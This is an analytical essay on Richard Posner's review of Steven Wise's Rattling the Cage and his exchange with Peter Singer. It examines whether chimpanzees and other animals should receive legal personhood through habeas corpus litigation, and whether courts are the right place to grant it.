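# Richard Posner's review of Rattling the Cage and his exchange with Steven Wise on animal rights

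## Wise's case that judges should give chimpanzees legal rights

In 2000 the American lawyer Steven Wise published *Rattling the Cage*, in which he asked judges to recognise chimpanzees and bonobos as legal persons with a few basic rights. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and one of the most influential legal scholars of his time, reviewed the book that December. He accepted most of what Wise reported about the minds of chimpanzees and still rejected the proposal. People who care about animals, he thought, should press for wider laws against cruelty and for vigorous enforcement of them. The exchange runs through these texts:

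- 2000: Wise publishes *Rattling the Cage: Toward Legal Rights for Animals*.
- December 2000: Posner (2000), in *Animal Rights*, reviews the book (110 Yale Law Journal 527).
- June 2001: Singer and Posner (2001), in *Animal Rights Debate between Peter Singer & Richard Posner*, exchange letters in the online magazine Slate. Peter Singer is the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975).
- 2002: Wise publishes a second book, *Drawing the Line*, and an article, "Rattling the Cage Defended".
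- 2004: Wise and Posner (2004) write neighbouring chapters for *Animal Rights: Current Debates and New Directions*, which Cass Sunstein and Martha Nussbaum edited.
- 2018 or later: Wise answers Posner and other critics point by point on a legal history website, in Famous Trials' *The Case AGAINST Recognizing Animals as "Persons" for Legal Purposes*.

Wise (1950–2024) studied chemistry, failed to get into medical school and became a lawyer in Boston, where he defended dogs that the authorities wanted to destroy as dangerous. Tischler, who worked with him for years at the Animal Legal Defense Fund, describes his reading of Singer's book in 1980 as the turning point (*Steven Wise Tribute, Part I*, 2024). He was the fund's president from 1985 to 1995, and he lost many cases. In one, he named a captive dolphin, Kama, as a plaintiff to stop a Boston aquarium from handing it over to the US Navy.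 A federal judge ruled in 1993 that Kama could not sue, because the Marine Mammal Protection Act authorises suits by persons, not animals. Wise came to think that such suits would keep him "nibbling at the edges" for his whole career. He spent seven years reading the history of law, from Mesopotamia onwards, to find out how people without rights had gained them, and the book grew out of that reading.

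Wise had written his book to persuade judges, and Posner (1939–2026), who answered it at length, was a federal judge. He sat on the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit from 1981 to 2017, was its chief judge from 1993 to 2000, and wrote some 3,300 opinions. The University of Chicago Law School (2026), where he taught from 1969, credits him with pioneering law and economics, the use of economic tools to analyse legal rules. He was also the best-known advocate of legal pragmatism, the view that judges should decide cases by facts and likely consequences rather than moral theory.

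### Persons, things and habeas corpus

A legal person is any entity, human or not, that the law treats as able to hold at least one legal right. The standard nonhuman example is the corporation, which can own property, sue and be sued, though nobody thinks it has a mind. A legal thing is something that people can own or the law can protect, but that cannot hold rights. Every animal in the United States was a legal thing when Wise wrote. Anti-cruelty laws do not change this. If an owner beats a dog, a prosecutor may charge the owner with a crime, but the dog has no legal claim against anyone, even if the prosecutor does nothing.

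Wise often described the boundary between persons and things as a great wall with humans on one side. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, who shared a platform with him in Boston in February 2000, thought Wise was making his task look harder than it was. In *Ten Lessons Our Constitutional Experience Can Teach Us About the Puzzle*, Tribe (2001) pointed out that churches, unions, partnerships and cities already hold rights, so lawyers are familiar with nonhuman persons. This correction is fair and helps Wise, but only somewhat, because corporations owe their personhood to statutes, and Wise wanted to win it for chimpanzees under the common law, which judges make case by case.

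Wise chose to use habeas corpus, a court procedure that tests whether someone's confinement is lawful. Anyone with a proper interest can petition on the captive's behalf. The court then orders the captor to justify the confinement, and frees the captive if the justification fails. Wise's most important precedent was *Somerset v. Stewart*, an English case of 1772, about which he later wrote a book. Waldau (2001) tells the story at length in *Will the Heavens Fall?* Charles Stewart had brought James Somerset, an enslaved African, from Virginia to England. Somerset ran away, and Stewart's agents caught him and chained him in the hold of a ship bound for Jamaica, where Stewart meant to sell him. The abolitionist Granville Sharp arranged for three English citizens to petition for habeas corpus. The captain replied that slavery and the slave trade were legal. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice,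 freed Somerset anyway, at the request of strangers and without waiting for Parliament, although the law of Virginia classed Somerset as property.

### The liberty argument

Western courts protect a person's bodily liberty and bodily integrity almost regardless of how much others would gain by violating them, so nobody may enslave or torture a human being. According to Wise, judges are protecting autonomy, which is people's ability to want things, choose between them and act on the choice. His short 2008 article, *An Argument for the Basic Legal Rights of Farmed Animals*, argues that autonomy gives a being dignity and dignity gives it a claim to these two basic liberties, so any being with enough autonomy has that claim.

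Wise required only a small amount of autonomy for legal rights, which he called practical autonomy and later tried to measure on a scale. A being has it if it can desire, can act intentionally to satisfy the desire, and has some sense, however dim, that it is the one who wants and tries. Wise had good reason to require so little, since hundreds of millions of humans would fail if judges demanded a moral sense or a grasp of justice, as he observed in *Dismantling the Barriers to Legal Rights for Nonhuman Animals* (2001). Chimpanzees meet Wise's requirement, so whatever reason judges have for protecting an ordinary person's liberty would also be a reason for protecting a chimpanzee's.

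Wise argues that autonomy is sufficient for legal personhood, not that it is necessary. Famous Trials quotes him insisting that his organisation never argued anything else. He needed the distinction because a theory that required autonomy would strip newborn babies of their rights.

Wise acknowledged that the law currently protects people only because they are human. But he argued that rights that rest on nothing but a shared intuition about humans are only as safe as that intuition, and he listed twentieth-century dictators who had not shared it. He also imagined a band of Neanderthals coming down tomorrow from the mountains of Andalusia, where they had lived unnoticed for 3,000 generations. He asked whether anyone would think it acceptable to cage them, breed them or infect them with diseases for research on the ground that they belong to another species.

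Tribe was not persuaded that autonomy and dignity are a firmer basis for rights than intuition. A California court had held that dignity requires letting a defendant argue his own case, but the US Supreme Court had just ruled unanimously that a defendant has no such right on appeal. According to Tribe, the Court's reason was the dignity of the judicial system. Tribe is surely right that no finding about a chimpanzee's brain will settle what dignity demands, and this defeats Wise's hope of an objective foundation for rights. The argument about Neanderthals survives the objection because it openly appeals to intuition.

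### The equality argument

The second argument starts from the rule that courts must treat like cases alike, and needs no theory of what liberty is for. It compares chimpanzees with humans who already have a right to bodily integrity, including infants, people with the most severe cognitive impairments, people in a persistent vegetative state, and babies who lack major parts of the brain. These humans have little or no autonomy in Wise's sense, and a healthy adult chimpanzee has more. A judge who upholds their rights but denies the chimpanzee's cannot be relying on mental ability, so Wise concludes that the judge is relying on "naked prejudice". Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases. Wise emphasized that he wanted to raise the chimpanzee's status and was glad that these humans had theirs.

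The usual reply is that rights depend on what kind of being one is. Humans normally reason and make moral choices, so the law gives every human the standing that normal humans have. Wise thought this reasoning would be absurd anywhere else, like admitting one person to Harvard because another got straight As. He argued that individuals should be judged by their own qualities.

Tribe replied that the law routinely sorts by group. A state can set the drinking age at twenty-one and make no exception for unusually mature twenty-year-olds. Wise also sorts by group, since he would free chimpanzees as a species without first testing each one's intelligence. Tribe's reply refutes the claim that judging by group is foreign to American law, but it doesn't show that species is the right group to use. A drinking age has a purpose, and a single cutoff avoids having to test each drinker's maturity. Someone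 who defends the species line still has to explain its purpose. Tribe's more serious worry was that if infants and people with advanced dementia have rights only because others are kind enough to grant them, they could lose those rights if others stopped being kind.

### The historical argument

Wise argues that lawyers inherited the line between humans and animals and that there is no good reason for it. Greek philosophers ranked all beings on a ladder, the Great Chain of Being, in which the lower existed to serve the higher, with plants serving animals, animals serving men, and slaves serving masters. Roman jurists wrote the same assumption into law, Justinian's codes preserved it, and the great writers on English common law adopted it almost whole and passed it to the Americans. Scientists have since abandoned the idea that the universe was designed for human benefit, but the legal rule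 it supported is still in force.

Other exclusions had similar support. In the 1850s the California Supreme Court barred Chinese witnesses from testifying against white people because it considered them an inferior race, incapable of progress past a certain point. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the US Supreme Court held that black Americans had no rights that white people had to respect. Later generations recognised that both courts had mistaken prejudice for a fact of nature, and Wise expects future generations to judge the rule about animals the same way.

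The historical argument is the weakest of the three. Posner called the history little more than padding, and inconsistent. Wise says that the law made animals things because people did not understand how much they have in common with us, and that it treated them like slaves. But slaveholders denied slaves rights while knowing that they had formidable minds, which suggests that ignorance about minds was never the reason the law withheld rights. Posner also found Wise's picture of the ancient world too simple. The Egyptians worshipped cats, and the Old Testament punishment for an ox that killed a man treated the animal rather like a rebel, which granted it "considerable dignity".

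The argument that remains is more modest. A rule's four-thousand-year history is no evidence that it is sound, and judges have previously had to give up old rules about who counts. Salon's February 2000 review, *Rattling the Cage*, reports that even this drew an objection from the primatologist Frans de Waal, who called the parallel with abolition outrageous because freed slaves can become full members of society and animals cannot.

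### The evidence about chimpanzees

Wise's case depends on what chimpanzees are like, and the longest chapter of the book surveys the research. Some of the most striking evidence concerns apes that people had raised or taught. Kanzi, a bonobo, could tell a request to fetch the ball in the bedroom from a request to take a ball to the bedroom, even with another ball in front of him. Lucy, a chimpanzee learning American Sign Language in a home in Oklahoma, met her tutor at the door each morning with a hug and made tea for both of them. Wild chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania can find particular trees and termite mounds across a range of eight to twenty-four square kilometres.

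Posner read the chapter as a judge reads an expert's report, and he found most of it convincing. On the strength of Wise's summary, Posner accepted that chimpanzees

- form mental representations of things;
- make tools as well as use them;
- count and do simple arithmetic;
- deceive one another, and empathise;
- are aware of themselves;
- have culture, in the sense of know-how that passes from one generation to the next.

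He thought chimpanzees are probably conscious, perhaps at the level of very small children. He also granted that anyone who knows them only from zoos may underrate them, because they develop much greater abilities in a stimulating environment.

Posner was unsure about Wise's claim that a chimpanzee raised among humans has the mental ability of a two- or even three-year-old child. He objected that children of that age can talk, while it was still unclear whether anyone could teach a chimpanzee to use language. He then partly withdrew the objection, since the capacity for language may be separate from the capacity to reason. The doubt does little to weaken Wise's case, because the equality argument compares chimpanzees with newborns and with people who have almost no mental function, and so doesn't depend on whether chimpanzees match a three-year-old.

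The law professor Richard Cupp later made a sharper criticism in *A Dubious Grail* (2007). Wise makes consciousness the foundation of autonomy, but Cupp points out that the survey of ten leading theories of consciousness in *Rattling the Cage* is subtitled "Nobody Has a Clue". Cupp expected judges to be wary of basing a right on a concept that scientists cannot define. Posner did not challenge the science but disagreed with Wise about what follows from it.

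### Which rights, and why judges should grant them

Wise wanted chimpanzees to have bodily liberty, which would keep them out of cages, and bodily integrity, which would keep them out of experiments. He did not want them to vote or go to school. *Rattling the Cage* opens with Jerom, a chimpanzee who had neither bodily liberty nor bodily integrity. Researchers at the Yerkes primate centre in Atlanta infected him with one strain of HIV when he was two and a half, a second when he was four and a third shortly before he turned five. He died of AIDS in February 1996, ten days before his fourteenth birthday, and had not played outdoors for eleven years.

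Laws protecting animals existed, but lawyers who tried to use them repeatedly found them limited. Salon describes a suit under the federal Animal Welfare Act to get company for Barney, a chimpanzee living alone in a zoo on Long Island. By the time a court agreed that a visitor to the zoo could bring the case, Barney had been dead for two years. An employee had shot him after he escaped and bit someone. Wise thought such laws would always fail animals, because somebody else has to choose to enforce them. A right would belong to the chimpanzee, and a guardian could go to court on the chimpanzee's behalf, as guardians do for children.

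Wise turned to judges because he believed they had the power and the duty to act. He argued that when someone brings a great injustice to the attention of common-law judges, they must test the rule that causes it against liberty, equality and fairness, using present knowledge, and change the rule if it fails. But he knew that judges are cautious, and he shaped his case accordingly. He wrote in *Drawing the Line* that if he were "Chief Justice of the Universe" he might make the capacity to suffer enough for personhood. No actual judge would do that, because the ruling would affect every farm and most laboratories in the country. Basing personhood on autonomy would include a few species at first, and he began with the two most like us. Even so, he did not expect quick success, and he quoted the economist Paul Samuelson's remark that ideas change "funeral by funeral".

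Posner compared Wise's method to the litigation that led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools. Lawyers had started from a Supreme Court doctrine that "separate but equal" facilities were constitutional. They first won rulings that certain facilities were not equal. Then they showed that a separate law school could never be equal, because a student there would miss the contacts on which a legal career depends. They used social science to extend the point to elementary schools. By then little of the doctrine remained, and the courts abandoned it and desegregated all facilities, even drinking fountains. Wise hoped to move in the same way from the rights of humans with little mental capacity to the rights of chimpanzees, and then to those of other species. Posner added that Wise's end point was less clear.

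Some of Wise's allies had a different worry about his step-by-step approach. Dorf on Law's *A Memorial Homage to Steven Wise* (2024) recalls a fear that judges would grant rights to a few "genius" animals and then feel entitled to treat cows, chickens and rats as things for good. The essay also offers some hope that the line between "genius" animals and the rest would come to look like a flimsy excuse, as the line between humans and other animals had to Wise.

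When the book appeared, Wise already had an organisation for bringing such cases. He founded the Center for the Expansion of Fundamental Rights in 1995, according to Hachette Book Group's *Steven Wise*, and the Nonhuman Rights Project says it was launched under him the same year. After more than a decade of preparation, the project's lawyers petitioned for habeas corpus in New York State in 2013 on behalf of four captive chimpanzees.

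## Whether mental ability can be the basis of a legal right

Posner agreed that chimpanzees probably have minds, but he did not think this gave judges a reason to free them. He objected that the law does not grant basic rights according to mental abilities such as self-awareness, reasoning and planning. He also feared that if judges began to do so, the humans with the least mental ability would suffer. Famous Trials prints both objections from his review, followed by Wise's replies.

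### Rights without mental ability

Posner granted that some rights, such as the right to vote, require mental ability. But people with almost no cognitive function keep their basic rights. He thought most of us would find it offensive to give a monkey greater rights than a person with a profound cognitive disability because the monkey had greater mental capacity, though he made a possible exception for people in a vegetative state. He also found it "distinctly odd" to match animals' rights to their intelligence. Parrots and ravens would get more protection than horses, and someone could joke that we may eat the other animals because they have no syntax. The law professor Richard Epstein added that when disabilities prevent people from using their rights, the usual response is to give them extra protection, because they are human.

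Wise replied that he had only ever called autonomy sufficient for basic rights, not necessary. This distinction logically defeats Posner's objection. Wise's claim implies that every being with autonomy should have those rights, but it implies nothing about beings without autonomy, so it is consistent with an unconscious infant having rights. To refute it, Posner would have to find a being that has autonomy but should not have the rights.

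Posner offers much less against the claim that mental ability is sufficient for a right. In his monkey example, the animal gets greater rights than a disabled person, whereas Wise asked only for rights that the disabled person already has. Posner's exception for people in a vegetative state suggests that mental function matters to him too. His example of parrots and horses is more relevant, since Wise would give some parrots a right that he had not claimed for horses. But Posner's only complaint is that most people would find this odd, and Wise answered with the law professor Christopher Stone's remark that every proposal to give rights to a new kind of holder sounds odd, frightening or laughable at first. Only Posner's conscious computer has the form of a counterexample, because it would have the mental ability but, he implies, no claim to the rights.

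Wise claims that judges protect liberty because they value autonomy. Humans without autonomy also have a right to bodily liberty, which is still some evidence against this claim. The simplest explanation is that judges protect people because they are human.

In *Legal Personhood and the Nonhuman Rights Project* (2010), Wise tried to meet this difficulty with a 1992 Massachusetts case about the medical care of a baby, Beth. When she was a month old, her car seat straps had cut off the oxygen to her brain in an accident, leaving her permanently unconscious. The state's highest court held that cognitive ability is not a prerequisite for basic liberties, and that incompetent people have the same claim to respect, dignity and "freedom of choice" as everyone else. Wise observed that Beth could not choose anything, and concluded that judges consider autonomy so important that they use a legal fiction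 to attribute it to a child like her. This is possible, but the court may have meant literally that cognitive ability is not required.

Anyone who holds that autonomy is only one source of rights must explain where Beth's rights come from. Wise denied that being human is enough, and said he had seen that view asserted but never argued for. His organisation's lawyers nevertheless agreed that humans who have never been conscious should have basic rights. Cupp (2015), in *Human Responsibility, Not Legal Personhood, For Nonhuman Animals*, found no explanation for this in their briefs. He asked why, if these humans' dignity does not depend on membership of the human community, every other animal would not have it too.

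The Hastings Center's *Chimpanzees Persons or Things* mentions social connection as one possible source. On this view, infants and people with profound cognitive disabilities are persons because of their relationships with others. The essay points out that Tommy and Kiko, two of the chimpanzees in the New York cases, have such relationships too, because humans raised them and they have spent their whole lives among humans. That would give Wise the second source he needs, though it would not help a chimpanzee in the wild.

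### How Wise measured autonomy

In *Drawing the Line*, which followed Posner's review, Wise tried to show how a judge could tell which animals have practical autonomy. Nobody can observe desire, intention or a sense of self directly, so he relied on experiments. Salon's review, *"Drawing the Line" by Steven M. Wise*, describes several of the tests:

- **Mirrors:** whether the animal recognises its own reflection, as adult apes do.
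- **Hidden objects:** whether it knows that something out of sight still exists. Alex, an African grey parrot, kept track of a nut that experimenters moved from one container to another.
- **Other minds:** whether it grasps that others have their own point of view. If a person playing fetch turns away, a dog will put the ball down where the person can see it.
- **Symbols:** whether it can use words or signs. Koko, a gorilla, knew about a thousand signs.

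Wise assessed his four-year-old son Christopher in the same way, and the boy passed by a smaller margin than one might expect. At age one, he might have done worse than an adult parrot.

Each species then received an autonomy value between 0 and 1. Humans score 1.0, chimpanzees 0.98, dogs 0.68 and honeybees 0.59. Elephants, parrots, dolphins, orangutans, gorillas and bonobos all score higher than dogs, in ascending order.

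According to Famous Trials' *Comparing Species*, Wise drew on the work of the zoologist Donald Griffin, and these numbers express how certain we can be that a species has autonomy at all. A dog's 0.68 means that Wise put the chance that dogs have practical autonomy at about 68 per cent. It does not measure a dog's intelligence or mean that a dog has two-thirds of a human's autonomy. This somewhat weakens Posner's complaint about matching rights to intelligence, because Wise set a low threshold and asked how good the evidence was that each species met it.

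Reviewers disagreed about where Wise put the cut-off for basic rights. Salon gives it as 0.70, which would admit elephants and parrots and narrowly exclude dogs. The Christian Science Monitor's *Don't slander your parrot* gives it as 0.9, the minimum score for a species that recognises itself in a mirror. The figures probably refer to different tiers, since Cupp notes that Wise placed African elephants, grey parrots and dogs in a second category below the great apes.

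The scale makes the choice of species less arbitrary, because anyone can check the experiments behind a score, but it does not explain the cut-off. The Monitor's reviewer asked why a honeybee should get 0.59 and not 0.58 or 0.60. A larger problem is that American civil courts usually accept a disputed fact if it is more likely than not. By that standard any score above 0.50 would be enough, so dogs and honeybees would both pass. Dogs scored low partly because scientists had done few formal studies of their intelligence, and it would be strange if a dog's liberty depended on what researchers had chosen to study.

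Epstein doubted that the definition excludes many animals. He argued that an animal with no sense of self could not hunt, defend itself or run away. The equality argument makes the limit even harder to defend, because, as Cupp points out, almost any animal has more autonomy than a baby who will never be conscious. Wise accepted that at some point the "psychological and political barriers" to equality for low-scoring animals become insuperable. It is sensible for an advocate to recognise this, but it means that politics as well as science sets the lower limit. When critics demanded a decisive line, Wise responded with his historical argument against the existing one, but even if that argument is right, it does not support a limit of 0.70.

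### Whether equality could lower human protection

Posner's other objection is that if the bright line between animals and humans disappears, the result may be worse treatment for humans and not better treatment for animals. "Equation is a reflexive relation," he wrote, so if chimpanzees equal human infants, human infants equal chimpanzees.

The property he needs is symmetry, which means that a relation always runs both ways, so *a* = *b* implies *b* = *a*. A relation is reflexive if everything has it to itself, as in *a* = *a*. Equality has both properties, so the slip doesn't affect his inference. But symmetry implies only that infants and chimpanzees would have the same status, which could be high or low. If both have a right to bodily integrity, they have the same status and infants have lost nothing.

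Posner's argument depends on a prediction about how people would behave, and Wise replied that nobody had given any reason to believe it. He dismissed it as a string of "mays" and "mights" and some "pop psychology". He said nothing like it had ever happened. Men did not lose the vote when women gained it, and white people did not become slaves when black people became free. He added that the critics worried about an unlikely harm to humans while ignoring the certain harm that humans do to animals.

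His examples are not close parallels. Women who campaigned for the vote wanted to remove sex as a condition and did not ask officials to measure anyone's abilities. Cupp fears that if a court freed chimpanzees because of their cognitive abilities, it would encourage people to consider individual ability whenever they think about rights. Over many years, he argues, they might become less willing to protect humans with limited cognitive abilities. He accepts that Wise's side wants to raise the status of animals without lowering anyone else's, and that "the sky would not immediately fall". It is difficult to find evidence for such a slow harm or to rule it out.

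American history gives Cupp some support, because people have lost basic protections when officials judged their minds inferior. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), for example, the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had labelled feeble-minded. But the line between humans and animals was secure at the time, which suggests that it protects vulnerable people less well than Posner assumed. A court could also limit the risk by treating mental ability as one of several routes to rights, as Wise does. Anyone who qualified by another route would then lose nothing.

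### Posner's appeal to moral intuition

In his Slate letters to Peter Singer, Posner explained what he would put in place of mental ability. Unlike Wise, Singer begins with suffering, and he holds that equal pains matter equally, whatever species feels them. He excludes only beings with no awareness of pain or pleasure and no preferences of any kind, which is "why pigs count, but lettuces don't". He accepts that mental ability can affect how bad it is to kill a being, but treats that as separate from how much we may make it suffer.

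Posner began with the fact that humans, like other animals, prefer their own kind, including their family, the group they live in, and their nation. He asked Singer to imagine a dog threatening a human infant. The only way to stop the dog from biting is to hurt it severely, causing it more pain than the bite would cause the infant. If equal pains count equally, we should let the dog bite. Posner thought any normal person would find that monstrous. He felt no need to defend this reaction, which he called "a moral intuition deeper than any reason that could be given for it". He wrote that if philosophy teaches that being human is morally irrelevant, philosophy will have to go.

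Posner thought that only facts could correct such intuitions. Some American states in the eighteenth century made sex with animals punishable by death, partly because people believed that it produced monsters, and the case for the penalty weakened once people learned that this was false. Descartes believed that animals feel no pain, and anyone who agreed with him would see no point in laws against cruelty. Posner valued the photographs and reporting in Singer's *Animal Liberation* for this reason, and said that people would do more for animals if they knew more about what animals feel and about cheap alternatives to hurting them. But his preference for humans did not rest on a belief that dogs feel nothing or that chimpanzees have no minds, so he saw no factual error for Singer to expose.

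Another of his examples supposes that a human life is worth 100 times as much as a chimpanzee's. The lives of 101 chimpanzees would then be worth more in total than one human life, so someone forced to choose between killing one human and killing 101 chimpanzees should kill the human. Any finite ratio leads to the same result if there are enough chimpanzees, provided that we can add the value of lives together. This is a problem for Posner too, because he had told Singer in the same letter that he was prepared to drop the claim that humans are *infinitely* more valuable. He can therefore avoid the result only by refusing to add the value of lives together.

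Posner also compared a person in the last stages of Alzheimer's disease with a dog whose mind is more active. Killing the person is murder, but a vet may lawfully kill the dog because it has become incontinent. Singer replied that people can say in advance how they want to be treated, and that healthy people have an interest in what will happen to them if they fall ill. Posner answered that some healthy people would gladly sign a contract to be killed if they became demented, and that a doctor who honoured it would be a murderer. This is a good answer, at least about the law, because it shows that the law was protecting something other than the person's earlier wishes.

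### Singer's replies

Singer challenged the authority of the intuition without saying what he would do about the dog. He noted that people had defended the persecution of homosexuals by appealing to sound moral instincts, and that the Nazis had appealed to "the healthy sensibility of the people". He argued that such reactions probably have evolutionary roots, so having them does little to show that they are right. He asked Posner how anyone could argue against racism in a society where racist intuitions were just as tenacious.

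Posner's answer to racism was to point out the false beliefs behind it. He thought argument would fail where racism serves a material interest, and noted that Americans had argued against slavery for years, but it took a war to end it. He similarly attributed changes in sexual morality to safer contraception, smaller families and the growth of service jobs that drew women into work. Singer doubted that new facts had caused all these changes. He also observed that Martin Luther King Jr., though not an academic philosopher, used ethical arguments.

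Posner is right that much racism has depended on bad biology. But his answer doesn't address a racist who has the facts right and simply prefers his own race, and Posner describes his own preference for humans the same way. "If we were cats we would put cats first," he wrote. He needs a reason to treat a bare preference for one's species differently from a bare preference for one's race, but he says only that race and sex have "come to seem" irrelevant while species has not.

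Singer also objected to the words "and should be" in Posner's claim that ethical argument "is and should be powerless against tenacious moral instincts". Singer offered some evidence against the factual claim that it is powerless. Readers kept telling him that *Animal Liberation* had changed their lives, including one who had owned a leather goods shop. The claim that it should be powerless is ethical, so anyone who gives a reason for it is making an ethical argument. Posner gave such reasons in his last letter. He wrote that moral arguments are inconclusive in a society whose members start from different premises, and that following them to their logical end leads to harsh results, such as forcing vegetarianism on a minority that very much wants to eat meat. These are reasonable worries for a pragmatist, but they are reasons about how people ought to decide, so Singer is right on this point.

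Singer replied to the example of the 101 chimpanzees that he had never said mental ability could be added up to decide which lives to save. This answers the version in Posner's third letter, where each chimpanzee has 1 per cent of a human's mental ability. It is a weaker answer to the original version, which compared the value of lives, because utilitarians normally add up value across individuals and Singer did not explain why they should not do so here.

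Singer and Posner were arguing about utilitarianism, so much of what Posner says does not apply to Wise. A legal right protects each individual without adding up harms and benefits across individuals. The writer Matthew Scully liked *Drawing the Line* for this reason, and his review contrasted its belief in the intrinsic value of each creature with "dreary utilitarian theories". Posner's examples are also emergencies in which someone must hurt either a human or an animal. A person could put the human first every time and still think that a chimpanzee has a right not to spend its life in a cage at a roadside zoo. The preference for humans has more force in medical research, where some people believe that giving up experiments on chimpanzees would lead to human deaths.

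Wise answered the claim that humans simply do rank themselves first by arguing that powerful groups have always given themselves a special status that entitled them to enslave others. He listed Egyptians and Hebrews, Greeks and barbarians, Christians and Muslims, and whites and blacks. These examples show that people judge poorly when their own interests are at stake, but not that every such distinction is wrong.

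### Animals that can suffer but score low

Some people who wanted animals to have rights also disliked Wise's reliance on mental ability. Kirkus Reviews' *Drawing the Line* complained that his scale extended to all species the habit of treating humans as the measure of everything, rather than combating it. Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell who supports animal rights, made the fullest criticism. In *NY Court Mishandles Misguided Lawsuit Seeking Personhood Status for Chimps* (2014), he argued that the most basic rights depend on the capacity to suffer. Children have a right not to be abused because abuse hurts them now, he reasoned, and the same reason applies to Tommy and to billions of chickens, cows, pigs and fish.

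Dorf acknowledged that Wise's lawyers were careful to call advanced mental abilities sufficient but not necessary for legal rights. He still worried about the impression left by their court papers, which listed many human-like abilities, including episodic memory, mental time travel, symbolic culture and tool-making. He feared that such lists would lead judges to recognize a few "genius" animals as legal persons and go no further. The distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions defends Wise well against Posner but helps little here, because a judge can accept it and still extend rights no further than chimpanzees.

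Wise left suffering out of his argument because he had to persuade judges, and he told readers of *Drawing the Line* that he was presenting "a legal, and not a philosophical, argument".

Dorf had softened by the time Wise died in 2024. That year he wrote in Dorf on Law that he hoped a line around "genius" animals would not last, and he drew this hope from his own life. Between 1996 and 2006 he gave up eating mammals, then birds, then fish, then dairy and eggs, and at each stage his excuse for stopping there did not fit the facts. He also knew someone who refused to eat any animal "with an attentive mother", could never say why that mattered, and eventually became a vegan. But Dorf admitted that people can also keep a bad excuse permanently, and that some who refuse to visit captive elephants have not changed what they eat.

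## Whether courts should be the ones to make the change

A judge could accept Wise's whole argument about autonomy and still agree with Posner that a court should dismiss the chimpanzee's case. Posner thought courts were badly placed to build a system of animal rights and that other parts of the law could protect animals better.

Posner did not object to judges making law. He began his review with Oliver Wendell Holmes's view that courts do legislate, but only in small steps, and he read Wise's book as an attempt to show judges which steps to take. As a judge, he went further. In 2017 his court decided the case of Kimberly Hively, a part-time teacher who said that an Indiana college had refused her full-time work because she was a lesbian. The majority ruled that the 1964 federal ban on sex discrimination in employment covers sexual orientation, although Congress had considered bills to that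 effect for decades without passing one. Most of the majority presented the ruling as a reading of the statute's words. Posner agreed with the result but wrote separately that the Congress of 1964 had not meant this, and that judges were giving an old statute a new meaning and should admit it.

So Posner did not believe that judges must always wait for a legislature. But a judge could foresee more in the 2017 case than in one about a right to liberty for chimpanzees. Employers had been subject to discrimination law for half a century, and the 2017 ruling added a group of people who could sue under it. No similar body of law existed for chimpanzees' liberty.

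### Where the first step leads

Wise planned to start with chimpanzees and bonobos. Posner replied that judges "want to have some idea of where the path leads", even if they cannot see its end clearly, and that Wise had not given them one. The other critics Famous Trials quotes had the same worry. Epstein said that if the line between humans and chimpanzees is no longer decisive, another must be, and asked whether it falls between apes and horses, or between cows and snails. Cupp predicted a flood of lawsuits over which of the world's billions of animals are intelligent enough to qualify. In his 2007 article, he had treated limited personhood for a few species as a stepping stone towards ending animals' status as property altogether.

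Wise replied that nobody thinks we should refuse to take first steps against climate change because later steps may cost more or raise harder questions. This is a fair reply to someone who opposes any first step. But people who support a first cut in emissions know what the later cuts are for, and Posner was asking for roughly that kind of knowledge about animal rights. Wise's scale of practical autonomy, published two years after the review, provided some of it.

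Wise also had a tactical reason to say little about the later steps, because, as Famous Trials' *Animal Rights on Trial (2013-2022)* explains, a suit on behalf of cattle would have brought in ranchers, dairy farmers and food producers. Posner had identified a real difficulty that Wise never fully resolved. A lawyer who tells a judge that rights will eventually extend to dairy cows will probably lose, but one who says they will stop with the apes has to explain why, and the equality argument offers no reason to stop there.

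Still, judges have taken large first steps without knowing what would follow. In Somerset's case, Lord Mansfield worried aloud about the 14,000 or 15,000 enslaved people then thought to be in England, but he freed Somerset without settling what would happen to the rest.

### Predators, habitats and sheep

Posner followed this objection with a page of questions that he said Wise had not tried to answer. Among them were:

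- whether an animal's right to life would oblige people to protect it from other animals;
- what habitats people would have to create and maintain;
- whether human rights take priority when they collide with animal rights, and whether human convenience counts for anything;
- what to do when a law that protects wolves endangers sheep;
- whether species have rights or only individual animals, in which case special protection for endangered species might count as unequal treatment;
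- whether domestication is a form of slavery.

Posner doubted that common-law courts could resolve questions of animal rights without legislatures, and wrote that Wise was asking judges "to set sail on an uncharted sea without a compass".

Wise called these straw men. He said legal rights bind only humans, so a person has no legal right against a bear, a hurricane or a falling tree, and a chimpanzee would have none against a leopard. That answers the question about predators and Epstein's question whether we would have to train the lion to lie down with the lamb. Wise also pointed out that nobody withholds all rights from children until someone has settled whether they may vote, testify or sign contracts. He said it would be unprecedented to refuse an entity every right because judges would then face new claims. He argued that judges' only job is to decide, and that they are guided by the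 values they already use in cases about humans.

The reply about children works well against Epstein, who had asked which animal could vote or worship. It works less well against the questions about human convenience and domestication, because these concern what humans may do to animals, which is what Wise wanted the law to limit. His best defense was to ask for very little. *The rights of chimpanzees (and other sentient animals)* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) quotes an article in which Singer describes the right at stake in a recent Michigan case as a right not to lose one's bodily liberty "without sufficient cause". That wording leaves room for human interests, but it also means that a judge must decide what counts as sufficient cause for keeping a chimpanzee, with no earlier cases to go by.

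Posner's question about habitats has since reached the courts in a modest form. A chimpanzee who has lived in a cage for years cannot simply be set free, so the Nonhuman Rights Project, Wise's organisation, asks judges to send its clients to sanctuaries. In 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court counted this against five zoo elephants, reasoning that habeas corpus is for release and the project wanted only a transfer "from one form of confinement to another". Hiraoka (2026), writing for a Hawaiʻi appeals court in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu*, gave the same reason. It isn't decisive, since courts have long used the writ to move a child from one guardian to another. But a judge who ordered a transfer would still have to decide how much space liberty requires. The Hawaiʻi case concerns two elephants, Mari and Vaigai, whose zoo enclosure covers 1.5 acres. According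 to Angarone (2026), in *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity*, the project wants them in a sanctuary closer in size to the 6,400 acres they could roam in the wild.

### The comparison with *Brown*

Posner thought the litigation behind *Brown v. Board of Education* was a bad model for Wise, and called him "another deer frozen in the headlights" of the decision. He thought lawyers who admired *Brown* had come to see every injustice as a civil rights case for the courts, and so overlooked what legislation or property law could do.

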